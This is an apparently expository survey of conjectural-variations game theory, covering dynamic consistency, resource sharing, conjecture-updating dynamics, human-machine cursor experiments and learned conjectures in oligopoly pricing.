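First-year output equals the open-loop output of 2/7 when m = 0 and the feedback output of 7/23 when m = 1/3. When m = 1, each firm expects its rival to absorb the whole fall in demand, so it produces 1/3, the same as if there were no second year. Any slope m between −1 and 3 satisfies the second-order condition, so weakly consistent conjectures support first-year outputs from just over 0.2 to just under 0.385.

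Fershtman and Kamien proved that every open-loop Nash equilibrium is a weak control-consistent equilibrium. The converse fails in the example, where only one of the outcomes that pass the weak test is an open-loop equilibrium. Tidball's later summary of the result, which says that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide, is therefore incorrect.

If predictions must also be correct from other initial levels of demand, m can take only one value. In the second year, two firms that correctly predict each other must each produce s/3. A straight-line conjecture that is correct at more than one level of s must therefore be s/3, so m = 1/3.

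### Why feedback-consistency gives a Nash equilibrium

Jean-Marie and Tidball's main theorem is that in games with a finite horizon and conjectures based on the state, the feedback-consistent equilibria are exactly the feedback Nash equilibria.

The proof uses dynamic programming, which solves a planning problem backwards from the last period. Let φ₂(s, t) be the action that player 1 expects from player 2 in state s at time t. Once player 1 puts this rule into its payoff and into the rule of motion, it has a problem with no other decision-maker in it. Let W₁(s, t) be the most that player 1 expects to earn from time t onwards. Then

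W₁(s, t) = max over x of { π₁(s, x, φ₂(s, t)) + W₁(f(s, x, φ₂(s, t)), t + 1) },

with W₁ equal to zero after the last period. The action that achieves the maximum in each state is player 1's optimal rule.

In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each player's rule solves this equation with the rival's actual rule in place of φ₂. Feedback-consistency makes the conjectured and actual rules identical, so the two equations are the same. Conjectures are therefore feedback-consistent if and only if they form a feedback Nash equilibrium. The same proof works when conjectures also depend on the last period's actions, provided those actions are counted as part of the state.

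In the durable-good duopoly, start with the second year and suppose that each firm expects its rival to produce ks. The best reply is (s − ks)/2. The conjecture is consistent if k = (1 − k)/2, so k = 1/3, and each firm earns s²/9. In the first year, firm 1 then chooses x₁ to maximise

x₁(s − x₁ − y₁) + (s − x₁ − y₁)²/9.

If each firm's rule must match the other's conjecture about it, the solution is 7s/23 for each firm. When s = 1, this gives the feedback row of the table. If a firm sold one unit more than its rule prescribes, its rival would produce a third of a unit less in the second year, exactly as the firm expected.

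The static test gives a different answer for the second year alone. With no costs, the consistent conjecture is −1 and the price is zero, whereas the feedback-consistent conjecture gives the Cournot price of s/3. Both tests require the conjecture to agree with the rival's optimal response, but they differ in what the conjecture depends on. With a static conjecture, the firm predicts how its rival responds to the output it is choosing now. The conjecture ks does not depend on that output, so its slope with respect to the firm's current output is zero, which is the Cournot conjecture. The firm's choice can affect its rival only by changing the next period's state, which the rival can see by then.

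The theorem thus reconciles consistency with Nash equilibrium partly by excluding the kind of belief that caused the conflict. If the conjecture again depends on the firm's current action, the firm's first-order condition regains the static term r₁ · ∂π₁/∂y, along with a similar term for the effect on the future state. Jean-Marie and Tidball note that using such conjectures in discrete time requires justifying how every player can believe that its opponents see its move before they choose their own. They also cite a 1986 model of monetary policy by Başar, Turnovsky and d'Orey in which the players treat each instant as a static game and apply Bresnahan's test to it. A changing state therefore does not remove the conflict by itself.

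The distinction also explains why the conjecture of −0.126 in Dockner's model of firms with adjustment costs fails the static test. Each firm's beliefs are consistent in the dynamic game because it correctly expects its rival's rule for changing output. That rule produces a gradual response, but the static test checks the conjecture against a different one.

The equivalence doesn't explain how players find the right rules. As in the static case, finding consistent conjectures requires knowing everyone's payoffs, which Jean-Marie and Tidball acknowledge. Checking them is easier, and for the weak test players only need to watch what happens, though they learn nothing about states that never occur.

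### Sharing a resource that runs out

*Consistent conjectures in a dynamic model of non-renewable resource management* (Quérou and Tidball, 2012) applies these ideas to two users of a stock that does not grow back. If they consume c₁ and c₂ in a period, the stock falls by c₁ + c₂. Each user's payoff in a period is the logarithm of its own consumption, and a payoff one period later counts β times as much, with β between 0 and 1. The users know how the stock changes but not each other's payoffs.

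If the users maximise their joint payoff, each takes a share (1 − β)/2 of the remaining stock in every period. At the feedback Nash equilibrium, each takes (1 − β)/(2 − β). With β = 0.9, each user takes 5% under joint maximisation, leaving 35% of the stock after ten periods, and 9.1% at the Nash equilibrium, leaving 13%. Each user takes more at the Nash equilibrium because the other user will consume part of whatever it saves.

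Open-loop play removes this motive. Suppose the two users commit to fixed schedules that together exhaust the stock, and neither can plan to take what is already allotted to the other. Each user then chooses only how to spread a fixed total over time, and if the totals are equal, the result is the cooperative path.

Quérou and Tidball first assume that each user expects the other to take a constant share a of the stock. The best reply is then to take a share (1 − β)(1 − a), and setting this equal to a gives the feedback Nash share. Their example adds an infinite horizon to the setting of the 2005 theorem. They present it as extending the theorem from repeated games to games with a changing state, but the theorem already covered a changing state.

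In their second version, each user expects the other's consumption to be

a × (current stock) + b × (the user's own consumption last period).

If b is positive, a user who takes more now expects the other to take more next period, as in tit-for-tat. The outcome then depends on how much the users consume at the start. For β = 0.9, Quérou and Tidball's formulas give the following results.

| Share each user takes at the start | a | b | Stock left after 10 periods |
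|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.04 | 2.33 | 54% |
| 5% (cooperative) | 0 | 0.90 | 35% |
| 7% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 22% |
| 9.1% (feedback Nash) | 0.09 | 0 | 13% |
| 12% | 0.16 | −0.23 | 6% |

In each row, both users keep taking the same share forever, and each correctly predicts what the other takes. Quérou and Tidball conclude that users with simple beliefs can learn to cooperate, and that a low enough start conserves even more of the stock than cooperation does. In that last case, the users get a lower payoff than they would by cooperating.

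They describe these solutions as feedback-consistent, but their calculation matches beliefs with actions only along the path that occurs. This is the weak test, and it again supports a wide range of outcomes, here any constant share below one half. In the cooperative row, a user who took one extra unit would expect the other to take 0.9 of a unit more next period. This expected response sustains cooperation, but the other user, following their own optimal rule, would actually take about 0.05 of a unit less because the stock would be smaller.

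Requiring the whole rules to match leaves only the Nash row. User 1's best rule depends on its own previous consumption, because it expects user 2 to respond to that. But user 2 expects user 1's rule to depend on user 2's previous consumption. The best rule and the expected rule can be the same function only if b is zero, and a must then be the feedback Nash share.

This also weakens the paper's proposal to tax extraction so that consumption starts low and users settle on a more cooperative path. In the table, a and b change along with the starting share. If users begin with the Nash beliefs and a tax restrains them for only one period, their best choice afterwards is still 9.1% of whatever is left. The tax would have to change what they expect of each other as well as what they consume. Quérou and Tidball support the cooperative start by adding a separate procedure in which users revise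 their conjectures by trial and error.

They also simulate a resource that regrows, because they have no exact solution for this case. The stock left after extraction is raised to the power 0.5, β is 0.8, and the stock starts at 0.5. When each user starts at the cooperative consumption of 0.15, the simulated path stays close to the cooperative one, and the gap between expected and actual consumption is small after about ten periods. Starting at 0.18 leaves a smaller stock than cooperation does. The simulations show that the path still depends on the starting point when the resource regrows. They test beliefs only along the simulated path, so they don't show that the beliefs would be right if a user deviated.

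## Do mutual adjustments of conjectures settle, and do people follow them?

Two players with wrong conjectures could try to correct them step by step. One player works out its best response under its current conjecture. The other adopts the slope of that response as its new conjecture and works out its own best response, and the players keep alternating in this way. If the process settles, each conjecture matches the other player's response and the players have reached a CCVE. Calderone and colleagues worked out when the process settles in two-player games with quadratic costs. Three of the four also ran experiments in which a machine carried out the updates while playing against people.

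### Each response becomes the next conjecture

Let player 1 choose x and player 2 choose y. Apart from linear terms, player 1's cost is

½A₁x² + B₁xy + ½D₁y²,

and player 2's cost has the same form with the roles exchanged. If player 1 holds a straight-line conjecture with slope r₁, its first-order condition is

A₁x + B₁y + r₁(B₁x + D₁y) + constant = 0.

Solving for x gives another straight line, with slope

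−(B₁ + D₁r₁) / (A₁ + B₁r₁).

A linear conjecture therefore always produces a linear response, and the players never need more complicated conjectures. The slope of player 1's response becomes player 2's next conjecture, r₂, and player 2's response then supplies the next r₁. The slopes stop changing when

r₂(A₁ + B₁r₁) + B₁ + D₁r₁ = 0 and
r₁(A₂ + B₂r₂) + B₂ + D₂r₂ = 0.

These are coupled Riccati equations, which are common in control theory and contain products of the unknowns. If each player controls several actions, the slopes become matrices L₁ and L₂, and the first equation becomes L₂ᵀ(A₁ + B₁ᵀL₁) + B₁ + D₁L₁ = 0, where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. The linear terms of the costs do not appear in either version, so one can solve for the slopes first and then find the intercepts and actions from linear equations.

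In the duopoly with rising marginal cost and a = 1, the update is r → −1/(4 + r). The same formula gives a firm's most profitable conjecture given its rival's conjecture, so updating from zero again leads to the consistent value of about −0.268.

### Two fixed points, one of which attracts

The game in the human-machine experiments has a person who chooses h and a machine that chooses m. Their costs are

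person: ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
machine: ½m² + h² − hm.

Suppose the machine follows the rule m = Lh. A person who allows for this rule has a response with slope (7L − 5)/(5L − 15). If the machine conjectures that the person's slope is s, its own best response has slope (1 − 2s)/(1 − s). Putting the first formula into the second gives the update for the machine's slope:

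L → (9L + 5)/(2L + 10).

A machine that expects no reaction from the person starts with L = 1, since its best response is then to copy h. The updates raise L to 1.167, 1.257 and 1.303, approaching (−1 + √41)/4, about 1.351, where the person's slope is about −0.54. The fixed-point equation, 2L² + L − 5 = 0, has a second solution at about −1.851.

The derivative of the update, 20/(L + 5)², is 0.496 at the first solution, so each update near it roughly halves a small error. At the second solution the derivative is 2.017, so each update roughly doubles a small error. A machine that started at −1.8 would move to −1.75, then −1.65, and eventually reach 1.351 as well.

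Calderone and colleagues' method for finding fixed points and testing their stability also works for several actions. The coefficients of the update form a matrix with rows (10, 2) and (5, 9). Multiplying this matrix by the column (1, L) gives (10 + 2L, 5 + 9L), and dividing the second entry by the first gives the next L. L is therefore a fixed point when (1, L) is an eigenvector, a column that the matrix rescales without changing its direction.

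The two eigenvectors here are (1, 1.351) and (1, −1.851). Multiplication stretches them by factors of 12.70 and 6.30, which are their eigenvalues. Repeated multiplication turns any other column towards the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, so 1.351 is the stable solution. The ratio of the eigenvalues, 6.30/12.70, is again 0.496.

So far this uses only first-order conditions. The second-order check is that player 1's expected cost curves upwards along its conjecture:

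A₁ + 2B₁r₁ + D₁r₁² > 0,

with the same requirement for player 2. Both solutions pass in this game, so both are genuine CCVEs, and stability under updating gives a reason to expect the first. It also separates the two equilibria of the earlier game with cost 1.5x² + xy + y² − x, where consistency alone could not. Updating approaches the slope of −0.21 and moves away from −4.79.

### When updating goes wrong

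The process does not always settle. In the earlier game with cost x² + xy − y²/2, which has no consistent straight-line conjectures, the update is r → (r − 1)/(r + 2). Starting from 0.5, it gives −0.2, −0.667, −1.25, −3, 4 and then 0.5 again, so the cycle repeats. The matrix for this update has complex eigenvalues of equal size, so the conjectures don't converge to either eigenvector. In practice the players could not complete a cycle, because under a conjecture of −1.25 expected cost has no minimum, and so there is no best response from which to form the next conjecture.

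Updating can also settle on conjectures that maximise each player's expected cost instead of minimising it. Suppose each player's cost is x² + xy − 3y², where x is the player's own action and y is the other player's. The consistent slopes are about 0.27 and 3.73, and only the first puts each player at a minimum of expected cost. But updating moves away from 0.27 and towards 3.73, which gives a maximum. Calderone and colleagues warn that a stable solution may fail the second-order check, so that check has to follow the stability test.

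The number of possible fixed points grows with the number of actions. If one player controls two actions and the other three, the matrix has five eigenvectors, and each choice of two can give a fixed point, so there are up to ten. Calderone and colleagues prove that the stable fixed point uses the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, provided there is a clear gap in size between those eigenvalues and the rest. When describing their numerical examples, however, they say to take the smallest eigenvalues, which contradicts the theorem and would select −1.851 in the human-machine game.

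In one of those examples, one player has two actions and the other has three. Both start at the Nash equilibrium with flat conjectures and update 20 times. They reach the stable CCVE, where both have lower costs than at the Nash equilibrium, though the stable CCVE does not lower both players' costs in every game. Each player mispredicts the other's actions until the process converges.

In the other example, one player has 50 actions and the other has 60, and updating converged in all five randomly generated games. These games favoured convergence because the cost coefficients on a player's own actions were large (13) compared with those linking the two players' actions (each between −1 and 1), which keeps responses small.

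### The experiments and their predicted outcomes

A player needs both players' cost functions to calculate the updates, but could instead measure how the other player responds. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had a machine do this with people recruited online. *Scientific Reports* published their article in August 2025, but the numbers here come from the 2023 preprint and its supplement.

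Participants moved a cursor from side to side to set h between −1 and 1, and were told to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height was the square root of their current cost, which made small differences easier to see when the cost was low. Each of the three main experiments had 20 participants, and nobody took part in more than one. Sessions lasted 10 to 14 minutes and paid a fixed $2.

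Chasnov (2024) explains in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* that neither the person nor the machine had any information about the other's cost. The machine observed the person's action, but the person never saw the machine's.

The researchers chose the cost functions so that each theory predicted a different outcome. The costs in the last two columns follow from the formulas above.

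| Predicted outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Stable CCVE | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### A faster machine turns the person into a leader

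In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent on its own cost. It moved its action a fraction α of the way towards the person's action sixty times a second. Participants played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven values of α from 0 to 1. The computer sometimes reversed left and right between trials so that people could not memorise the best position.

With α = 0, the machine stayed at −0.2, and people settled close to −0.2, their best response. With α = 1, the machine immediately copied every movement, so people were in effect choosing h and m together. Their cost was then lowest at 0.2, and they settled close to that point. At each extreme, the average did not differ significantly from the equilibrium predicted for that α, but did differ significantly from the one predicted for the other. The faster machine therefore made people better off, lowering their predicted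 cost from 0.144 to 0.080.

This result implies that the participants must have responded to how the bar moved after the machine had reacted. If both players had used gradient play, each treating the other's action as fixed, changing the machine's speed would not have moved the resting point. In the researchers' simulation, the person tries a slightly different position, waits while the machine adjusts, and compares the costs.

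At intermediate speeds, the outcome depends on whether the person waits for the machine to adjust. With α = 0.003, the machine takes about four seconds to close half the gap. Someone who moves constantly sees how the cost varies with h while m hardly changes, which leads towards the Nash equilibrium, but someone who held the cursor at 0.2 and waited would end up with the Stackelberg cost. One participant apparently noticed this, commenting that the task "was abusable if you kept your cursor still".

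### A machine that updates its conjecture

The second experiment implemented the conjecture updates. The machine started with the rule m = h and kept its rule fixed for a 20-second trial. In the next trial, it added a constant δ to its action. It then estimated the slope of the person's response as the change in median h between the two trials divided by the change in median m.

For example, if L = 1 and δ = 0.1, a person who minimises cost moves from 0.2 to 0.183, while the machine's action rises from 0.2 to 0.283. The estimated slope is −0.0167/0.0833, or −0.2, which matches the theoretical value. The machine then switched to its best response to the estimated slope, and the next pair of trials began. Each participant went through ten rounds. If people respond optimally, the rounds should go as follows.

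| Round | Machine's slope | Person's slope | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1.167 | −0.345 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 1.257 | −0.436 | 0.262 | 0.329 | 0.065 | 0.036 |
| Limit | 1.351 | −0.540 | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |

Chasnov and colleagues report that the shift from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the CCVE was statistically significant in policy slopes but not in actions. Their table of test results shows that, by the last round, neither player's average slope differed significantly from the CCVE prediction, but the average actions differed significantly from both equilibria.

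The averages can be recovered from the test statistics, because each test compares the same data with a different equilibrium. The final slopes were about −0.49 for people and 1.31 for the machine, nearly 90% of the way from the Stackelberg values to the CCVE. The final actions, about 0.25 and 0.33, also moved toward the CCVE, as predicted, but only 65% and 75% of the way.

Too few rounds cannot explain the shortfall, since the predicted slope is already 1.350 in the tenth round. The display may contribute. At the CCVE slope, choosing 0.25 instead of 0.276 makes the bar only about 0.3% taller, too little to notice. Such an error affects the slopes less, because the machine estimates them from the difference between two trials, which cancels out a constant error.

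The updates benefit the person but not the machine, whose predicted cost more than doubles even though every new rule is a best response to an accurate estimate. After the first round, the machine's estimate implies that the person's response lies on the line h = 0.24 − 0.2m. If that line stayed fixed, switching to a slope of 1.167 would lower the machine's cost from 0.0200 to 0.0195. But the new rule changes the person's problem, which moves the line. The person shifts to 0.244, and the machine's cost rises to 0.0305.

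A best response to a correct conjecture can therefore be a poor choice of rule. The conjecture correctly predicts how the person responds when the machine changes its action under the present rule, but not when the machine changes the rule itself, as it does between rounds.

### Steering people to the machine's optimum

A machine that takes the second response into account can do much better. Whereas an ordinary Stackelberg leader commits to an action, the leader in a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium commits to a rule that makes its action depend on the follower's. The follower then chooses its best action under that rule. The leader picks the rule that leads to the outcome it likes best, and under fairly general conditions this can be the outcome it would choose if it controlled both players' actions.

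The machine's optimum in this game is (0, 0). Without a reaction from the machine, a person at that point would want to lower h, since each extra unit of h raises the person's cost by 2/15. But each extra unit of m lowers it by 22/75. If the machine raises m by 5/11 for every unit of h, the two effects cancel exactly:

2/15 − (5/11)(22/75) = 0.

The person then gains nothing by moving away from zero. This is the backwards calculation from the first section, but here the machine actually reacts, so a person who expects a slope of 5/11 is right.

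The same calculation works for almost any target in this game because the person's cost has a minimum along any straight line. The machine needs a rule whose line passes through the target at the right slope. The exceptions are targets where a small change in h would affect the person's cost but a small change in m would not, so the machine cannot offset the person's incentive to change h.

In the third experiment, the machine found the slope without knowing the person's cost. It used rules of the form m = Lh, which all pass through the machine's optimum, and again started with L = 1. In each pair of trials, it tried two slightly different slopes, compared its own median cost under each, and moved L in the direction that lowered that cost. This is gradient descent on the rule, and it accounts for the person's reaction because the measured cost reflects that reaction.

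The average outcome moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium to near the machine's optimum. In the last round, neither the actions nor the machine's cost differed significantly from their values at the optimum, but the slopes still did. The test statistics imply an average L of about 0.53, compared with a target of 5/11, or about 0.45. Even with perfect measurements, the procedure would have reached only 0.47 by the tenth round, which accounts for part of the gap.

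The preprint reports 20 participants for this experiment, but the relationship between its t-statistics and effect sizes fits about ten observations. A smaller sample makes real differences harder to detect, which weakens the evidence that people had reached the optimum. The large move away from the Stackelberg equilibrium is clear with either sample size.

Two variations support the main result. In one, another 20 people played against a machine that started with L = 0, and they also ended up near the machine's optimum. In the other, 18 people played against machines with nine different optima, spaced 0.1 apart around zero, and the machines steered them towards each one.

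Chasnov and colleagues say the steering happens at the human's expense, which is true relative to where the experiment began, since the person's predicted cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096. That is still well below the cost of 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium, because the two players' interests partly align.

They also suggest that people could reduce the machine's advantage if they too reasoned about rules, and that the machine could then respond with still more elaborate reasoning. They found no sign of this, but the participants had little chance to try, since they saw neither the machine's action nor its goal and had only a few minutes to work out how it learned.

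### Did the participants hold conjectures?

In the second and third experiments, the machine's rule was fixed within each trial, so the height of the bar depended only on the cursor. A participant who moved the cursor until the bar was as short as possible would find the best response to the rule without having any belief about the machine or even knowing it existed. In the theory, this person has a correct conjecture about the machine's slope. The data cannot show whether any participant had such a conjecture, and only the machine explicitly formed and revised one.

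This is stronger evidence for the equilibrium predictions than for the psychology behind them. As long as the machine reacts quickly and consistently, a person can use trial and error instead of a conjecture. The objection that the conjectured response never comes in a one-shot game does not apply here, because the machine responds while the person is still choosing.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, show that much depends on how costs are displayed. They repeated the gradient-descent experiment with one or two actions for each side and 30 people per version. As before, outcomes were near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly and moved towards the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading when it adapted quickly.

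Another 30 people then saw a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed their costs at nearby positions. The extra information moved outcomes back towards the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for the person. A likely reason is that the grid's costs were calculated with the machine's current action held fixed, so they were correct only if the machine did not respond (a conjecture of zero). Against a fast machine, these costs were wrong as soon as the person moved, whereas people who saw only their current cost learned the true effect of moving.

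### What the experiments leave open

The researchers chose costs for which the equilibria were far apart and the updates converged, so the experiments test whether people behave as predicted in a game where the updates should settle. Nobody has tried the same procedure with people in a game where the updates should cycle or approach a cost maximum.

Chasnov and colleagues also repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic costs and report shifts in the same directions. The person's cost, for example, was 1 − 2(1 − h)^0.175 (h + 1.1m)^0.5. With such a cost, a straight-line conjecture still produces a straight-line response, so curved responses remain untested.

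Having one action per side also made the machine's task easy, because it could estimate the person's response from two 20-second trials. With several actions, it would need a baseline trial plus one for each of its own actions. A machine with 50 actions would need 51 trials, or 17 minutes of play, for a single update, and the person's behaviour might change in the meantime. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. In the earlier example with δ = 0.1, if the person's median in the second trial were 0.01 too low, the estimated slope would be −0.36 instead of −0.2.

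Participants could not see the action m, so the results are limited evidence about people who can watch each other. Someone who saw m as well as the bar might recognise the rule and try to exploit it, for instance by accepting a higher cost for a few trials to influence what the machine learned. Participants also received a flat payment, which gave them no financial reason to find the exact minimum. They might have played more carefully if their pay had depended on their performance.

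A machine could instead try to learn the person's cost function, which Chasnov and colleagues deliberately avoided. The robot in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* estimates this function while helping a person with a wrist movement. In one experiment with 20 participants, the estimate for a representative participant settled after about 20 seconds, and the study describes the result as an apparent Nash equilibrium. With an estimated cost function, a machine could predict responses to rules it has never tried, but the predictions are only as accurate as the assumed form of the function. Measuring responses directly avoids that assumption but requires a new trial for every rule.

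When both players are people, the evidence points towards Nash equilibrium. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), pairs of people playing physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game mostly reached Nash solutions. People who played both roles, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions. Speed may explain why the results for pairs differ from the fast-machine results. Two people adapt at roughly the same pace, so neither sees the other's full reaction before moving again, and neither gets the leader's advantage that a person has when a machine copies their every movement.

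## Can players learn their conjectures from experience?

The machine in the last section could measure a person's response because it changed its own action on purpose and then waited. Firms usually have to learn from prices and outputs that their rivals are changing at the same time. A firm's belief may stop changing under these conditions and still be wrong about actions it never tries.

### Beliefs that fit the data

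In a conjectural equilibrium, each player does as well as it can given its expectations, and what it observes matches those expectations. The expectations have to be right only for the actions players actually take.

Suppose that in the zero-cost duopoly, where the price is 1 − x − y, firm 1 chooses its output x each period and firm 2 then plays its best response, y = (1 − x)/2. Firm 1 doesn't know this rule and believes that y = c + rx. It keeps the slope r fixed and, after each period, resets c so that the line passes through its latest observation. Firm 1's output converges for each of the slopes below.

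| Slope firm 1 believes in | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output, expected and actual | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| +1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.080 |

In every row, firm 1 ends up forecasting its rival's output exactly, but only the slope of −1/2 would also give correct forecasts if firm 1 chose a different output. A firm that conjectures a slope of +1 earns less than one that expects no response.

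Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, found the same pattern in a simulated exchange economy. Competitive behaviour was one conjectural equilibrium of their market. They then added an agent that modelled how the others responded to it. The system reliably converged to a conjectural equilibrium, but which one depended heavily on the agent's initial belief, because its actions tended to make its expectations come true. With some initial beliefs, the agent ended up worse off than if it had not modelled the others.

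In the duopoly, firm 1 could have found its mistake early. If it believes the slope is +1 and starts with c = 0, it produces 0.250 and then 0.219, while firm 2 goes from 0.375 to 0.391. These two observations are enough to calculate the true slope, −1/2. Once outputs settle, each new observation repeats the last one and adds no information about the slope.

A wrong model of the other players does not always change the outcome. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games*, study players who each observe a noisy total of their neighbours' influence and explain it with a simplified model. They use Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each player optimises given its model, and the model fits the data as closely as its form allows. If players treat their neighbours' influence as a constant, the Berk–Nash equilibrium is the same as the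 ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Zhu and Han also argue that play departs from Nash when a player tracks only some of its neighbours, but their own fitting condition implies otherwise. The player's best action depends only on the average influence, and its one free coefficient is enough to match that influence exactly unless the tracked average is zero. In this model, the player never expects its own action to affect the others, so tracking only some of them does not move play away from Nash. Conjectural variations matter because they are beliefs about the effect of one's own action.

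### Mistaking parallel movement for a response

Players can also try to learn the slope itself. James Friedman and Claudio Mezzetti's *Bounded Rationality, Dynamic Oligopoly, and Conjectural Variations* (2002) models firms that set prices for differentiated products. At each date a firm maximises profit over an infinite future, but uses a simple model of how its rivals will respond.

A simplified version shows how such beliefs can raise prices. In the earlier price-setting duopoly, where each firm sells 1 − (own price) + 0.8 × (rival's price), suppose each firm expects its rival to match a fraction r of any lasting price change one period later. Each firm discounts this delayed response to δr, where δ is the discount factor, and both prices settle at 1/(1.2 − 0.8δr). With r = 0, this is the Nash price of 0.83. With r = 1 and δ = 0.9, it is 2.08, not far below the 2.50 that maximises joint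 profit.

The firms could estimate r by comparing how far their prices have moved since the start. If the firms are identical and began at the same price, their prices have always moved together, so both conclude that r = 1. Neither has learned how its rival would respond to a price change that it made alone.

Alain Jean-Marie and Mabel Tidball built an explicit updating rule in *Adapting behaviors through a learning process* (2006), which Tidball and Quérou (2009), in *Conjectural Variations Equilibria*, set out. Each player holds a straight-line conjecture through a fixed benchmark pair of actions and plays its best action given that conjecture. It then observes the rival's action and works out which slope would have predicted it:

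observed slope = (rival's action − rival's benchmark) / (own action − own benchmark).

The new conjecture is a weighted average, with weight μ on the observed slope and 1 − μ on the old conjecture.

In the zero-cost duopoly, suppose both benchmarks are 0.4, μ is 0.5, and both firms start with a conjecture of zero. Each firm's successive outputs are 0.300, 0.267, 0.257 and 0.253, approaching the joint monopoly outcome of 0.25. Both firms always choose the same output, so the observed slope is always 1. Tidball and Quérou state that identical players with the same starting conjecture always converge to a slope of 1, for any μ between 0 and 1.

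When the two players differ, the limiting slopes must be reciprocals, because both players compute them from the same pair of actions. Each player then chooses its best point along the same line. Neither can gain from a small move along that line, so their curves of constant payoff are tangent at the point they choose. This is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality, where no change can help one player without hurting the other. Tidball and Quérou therefore call the limits "candidate" Pareto-optimal solutions.

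If the benchmarks in the duopoly are 0.4 for firm 1 and 0.2 for firm 2, the limiting slopes are 1/2 and 2, and the firms produce 1/3 and 1/6. Total output is again the monopoly level, and the firms divide it in proportion to their arbitrary benchmarks. Updating converges to this point from nearby conjectures if μ is below 2/3.

The learned conjectures are badly wrong away from observed play. At the symmetric limit, firm 1 believes that if it produced 0.30, firm 2 would too, and its own profit would fall from 0.125 to 0.120. But firm 2 would still produce 0.25 that period, and firm 1 would earn 0.135. If firm 1 tried this, it would use the rule to estimate a slope of 1.5 and become even more cautious about expanding. Under the rule, firm 1 assumes that it caused firm 2's entire distance from the benchmark. Hollway's comparison of outputs that move together after a demand shift also gave +1,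 whereas the consistent conjecture in this market is −1.

This kind of cooperation is also short-sighted. Tidball and Quérou apply the rule to two users of a stock that regrows each period to (what they leave)^α. Each user looks only one period ahead and weights next period's payoff by β. They learn to extract the amount that is best for both over that horizon. The table compares the resulting stock with the one far-sighted users would maintain.

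| α and β | Learned conjectures | Far-sighted Nash | Far-sighted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.286 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.269 |

The learned stock is always below the far-sighted cooperative level. It is also below the Nash level whenever αβ exceeds 1/2, so two users who cooperate over one period can deplete the resource more than two far-sighted rivals would.

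The result also depends on what players make conjectures about. Tidball reports that when short-sighted players each predict the other's action from the state of the resource, learning leads to the short-sighted Nash equilibrium if it converges. As in the durable-good duopoly, players with such conjectures expect no response to their current actions. If they instead make conjectures about how the rival's action varies with their own, learning leads to short-sighted cooperation, given symmetry and some conditions on the learning parameters. In Tidball's simulations of farmers who share groundwater, learning came close to far-sighted cooperation when the farmers also placed some value on next period's water level.

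### Price experiments that coincide

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, show that price experiments can create a conjecture when several sellers run them at the same time, even though a seller should be able to see how demand responds by varying its own price at random.

In their model, n sellers repeatedly set prices. Each seller's demand depends on everyone's price plus random noise, and no seller knows the demand function. Time runs in batches, and in each batch a seller goes through three steps:

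1. **Experiment.** The seller varies its price around a central value. In period t it charges (central price) + δZ, where δ is the size of the test and Z is random, for example 0 for the ordinary price and 1 for the test price.
2. **Estimate.** It fits a straight line to the batch's data by least squares, to explain its own sales by its own price and any rival prices it can see.
3. **Adjust.** It calculates the price that would maximise revenue if the fitted line were true, holding the observed rival prices at their averages, and moves its central price a fraction u of the way there.

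The problem arises in the second step. In the previous example, seller 1 faces demand 1 − p₁ + 0.8p₂. Suppose that neither seller sees the other's price. When seller 1 tests a price one unit higher, it loses one unit of sales, but if seller 2's price tends to be ρ units higher at the same moments, seller 1 gains back 0.8ρ. Because the regression includes only seller 1's price, the estimated slope combines both effects and equals −1 + 0.8ρ, an example of omitted-variable bias.

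The estimated slope is exactly the one that seller 1 would use if it believed that seller 2 raised its price by ρ for every unit of its own. Setting marginal revenue to zero gives

1 − p₁ + 0.8p₂ − (1 − 0.8ρ)p₁ = 0,

which is the first-order condition for a CVE in prices with a conjectural variation of ρ. Neither seller holds any belief about reactions, and neither even needs to know that the other exists.

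| Co-movement of tests, ρ | Estimated own-price slope | Price of each seller | Revenue of each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −1.2 | 0.714 | 0.612 |
| 0 (Nash) | −1.0 | 0.833 | 0.694 |
| 0.25 | −0.8 | 1.000 | 0.800 |

Suppose both sellers start at the Nash price of 0.833 with ρ = 0.25 and move all the way to their targets each time. Without sampling error, each sees average sales of 0.833 and a slope of −0.8, and fits the line 1.5 − 0.8p. The best price on that line is 0.9375, which becomes the first target. The next two targets are 0.977 and 0.991, and prices approach 1.

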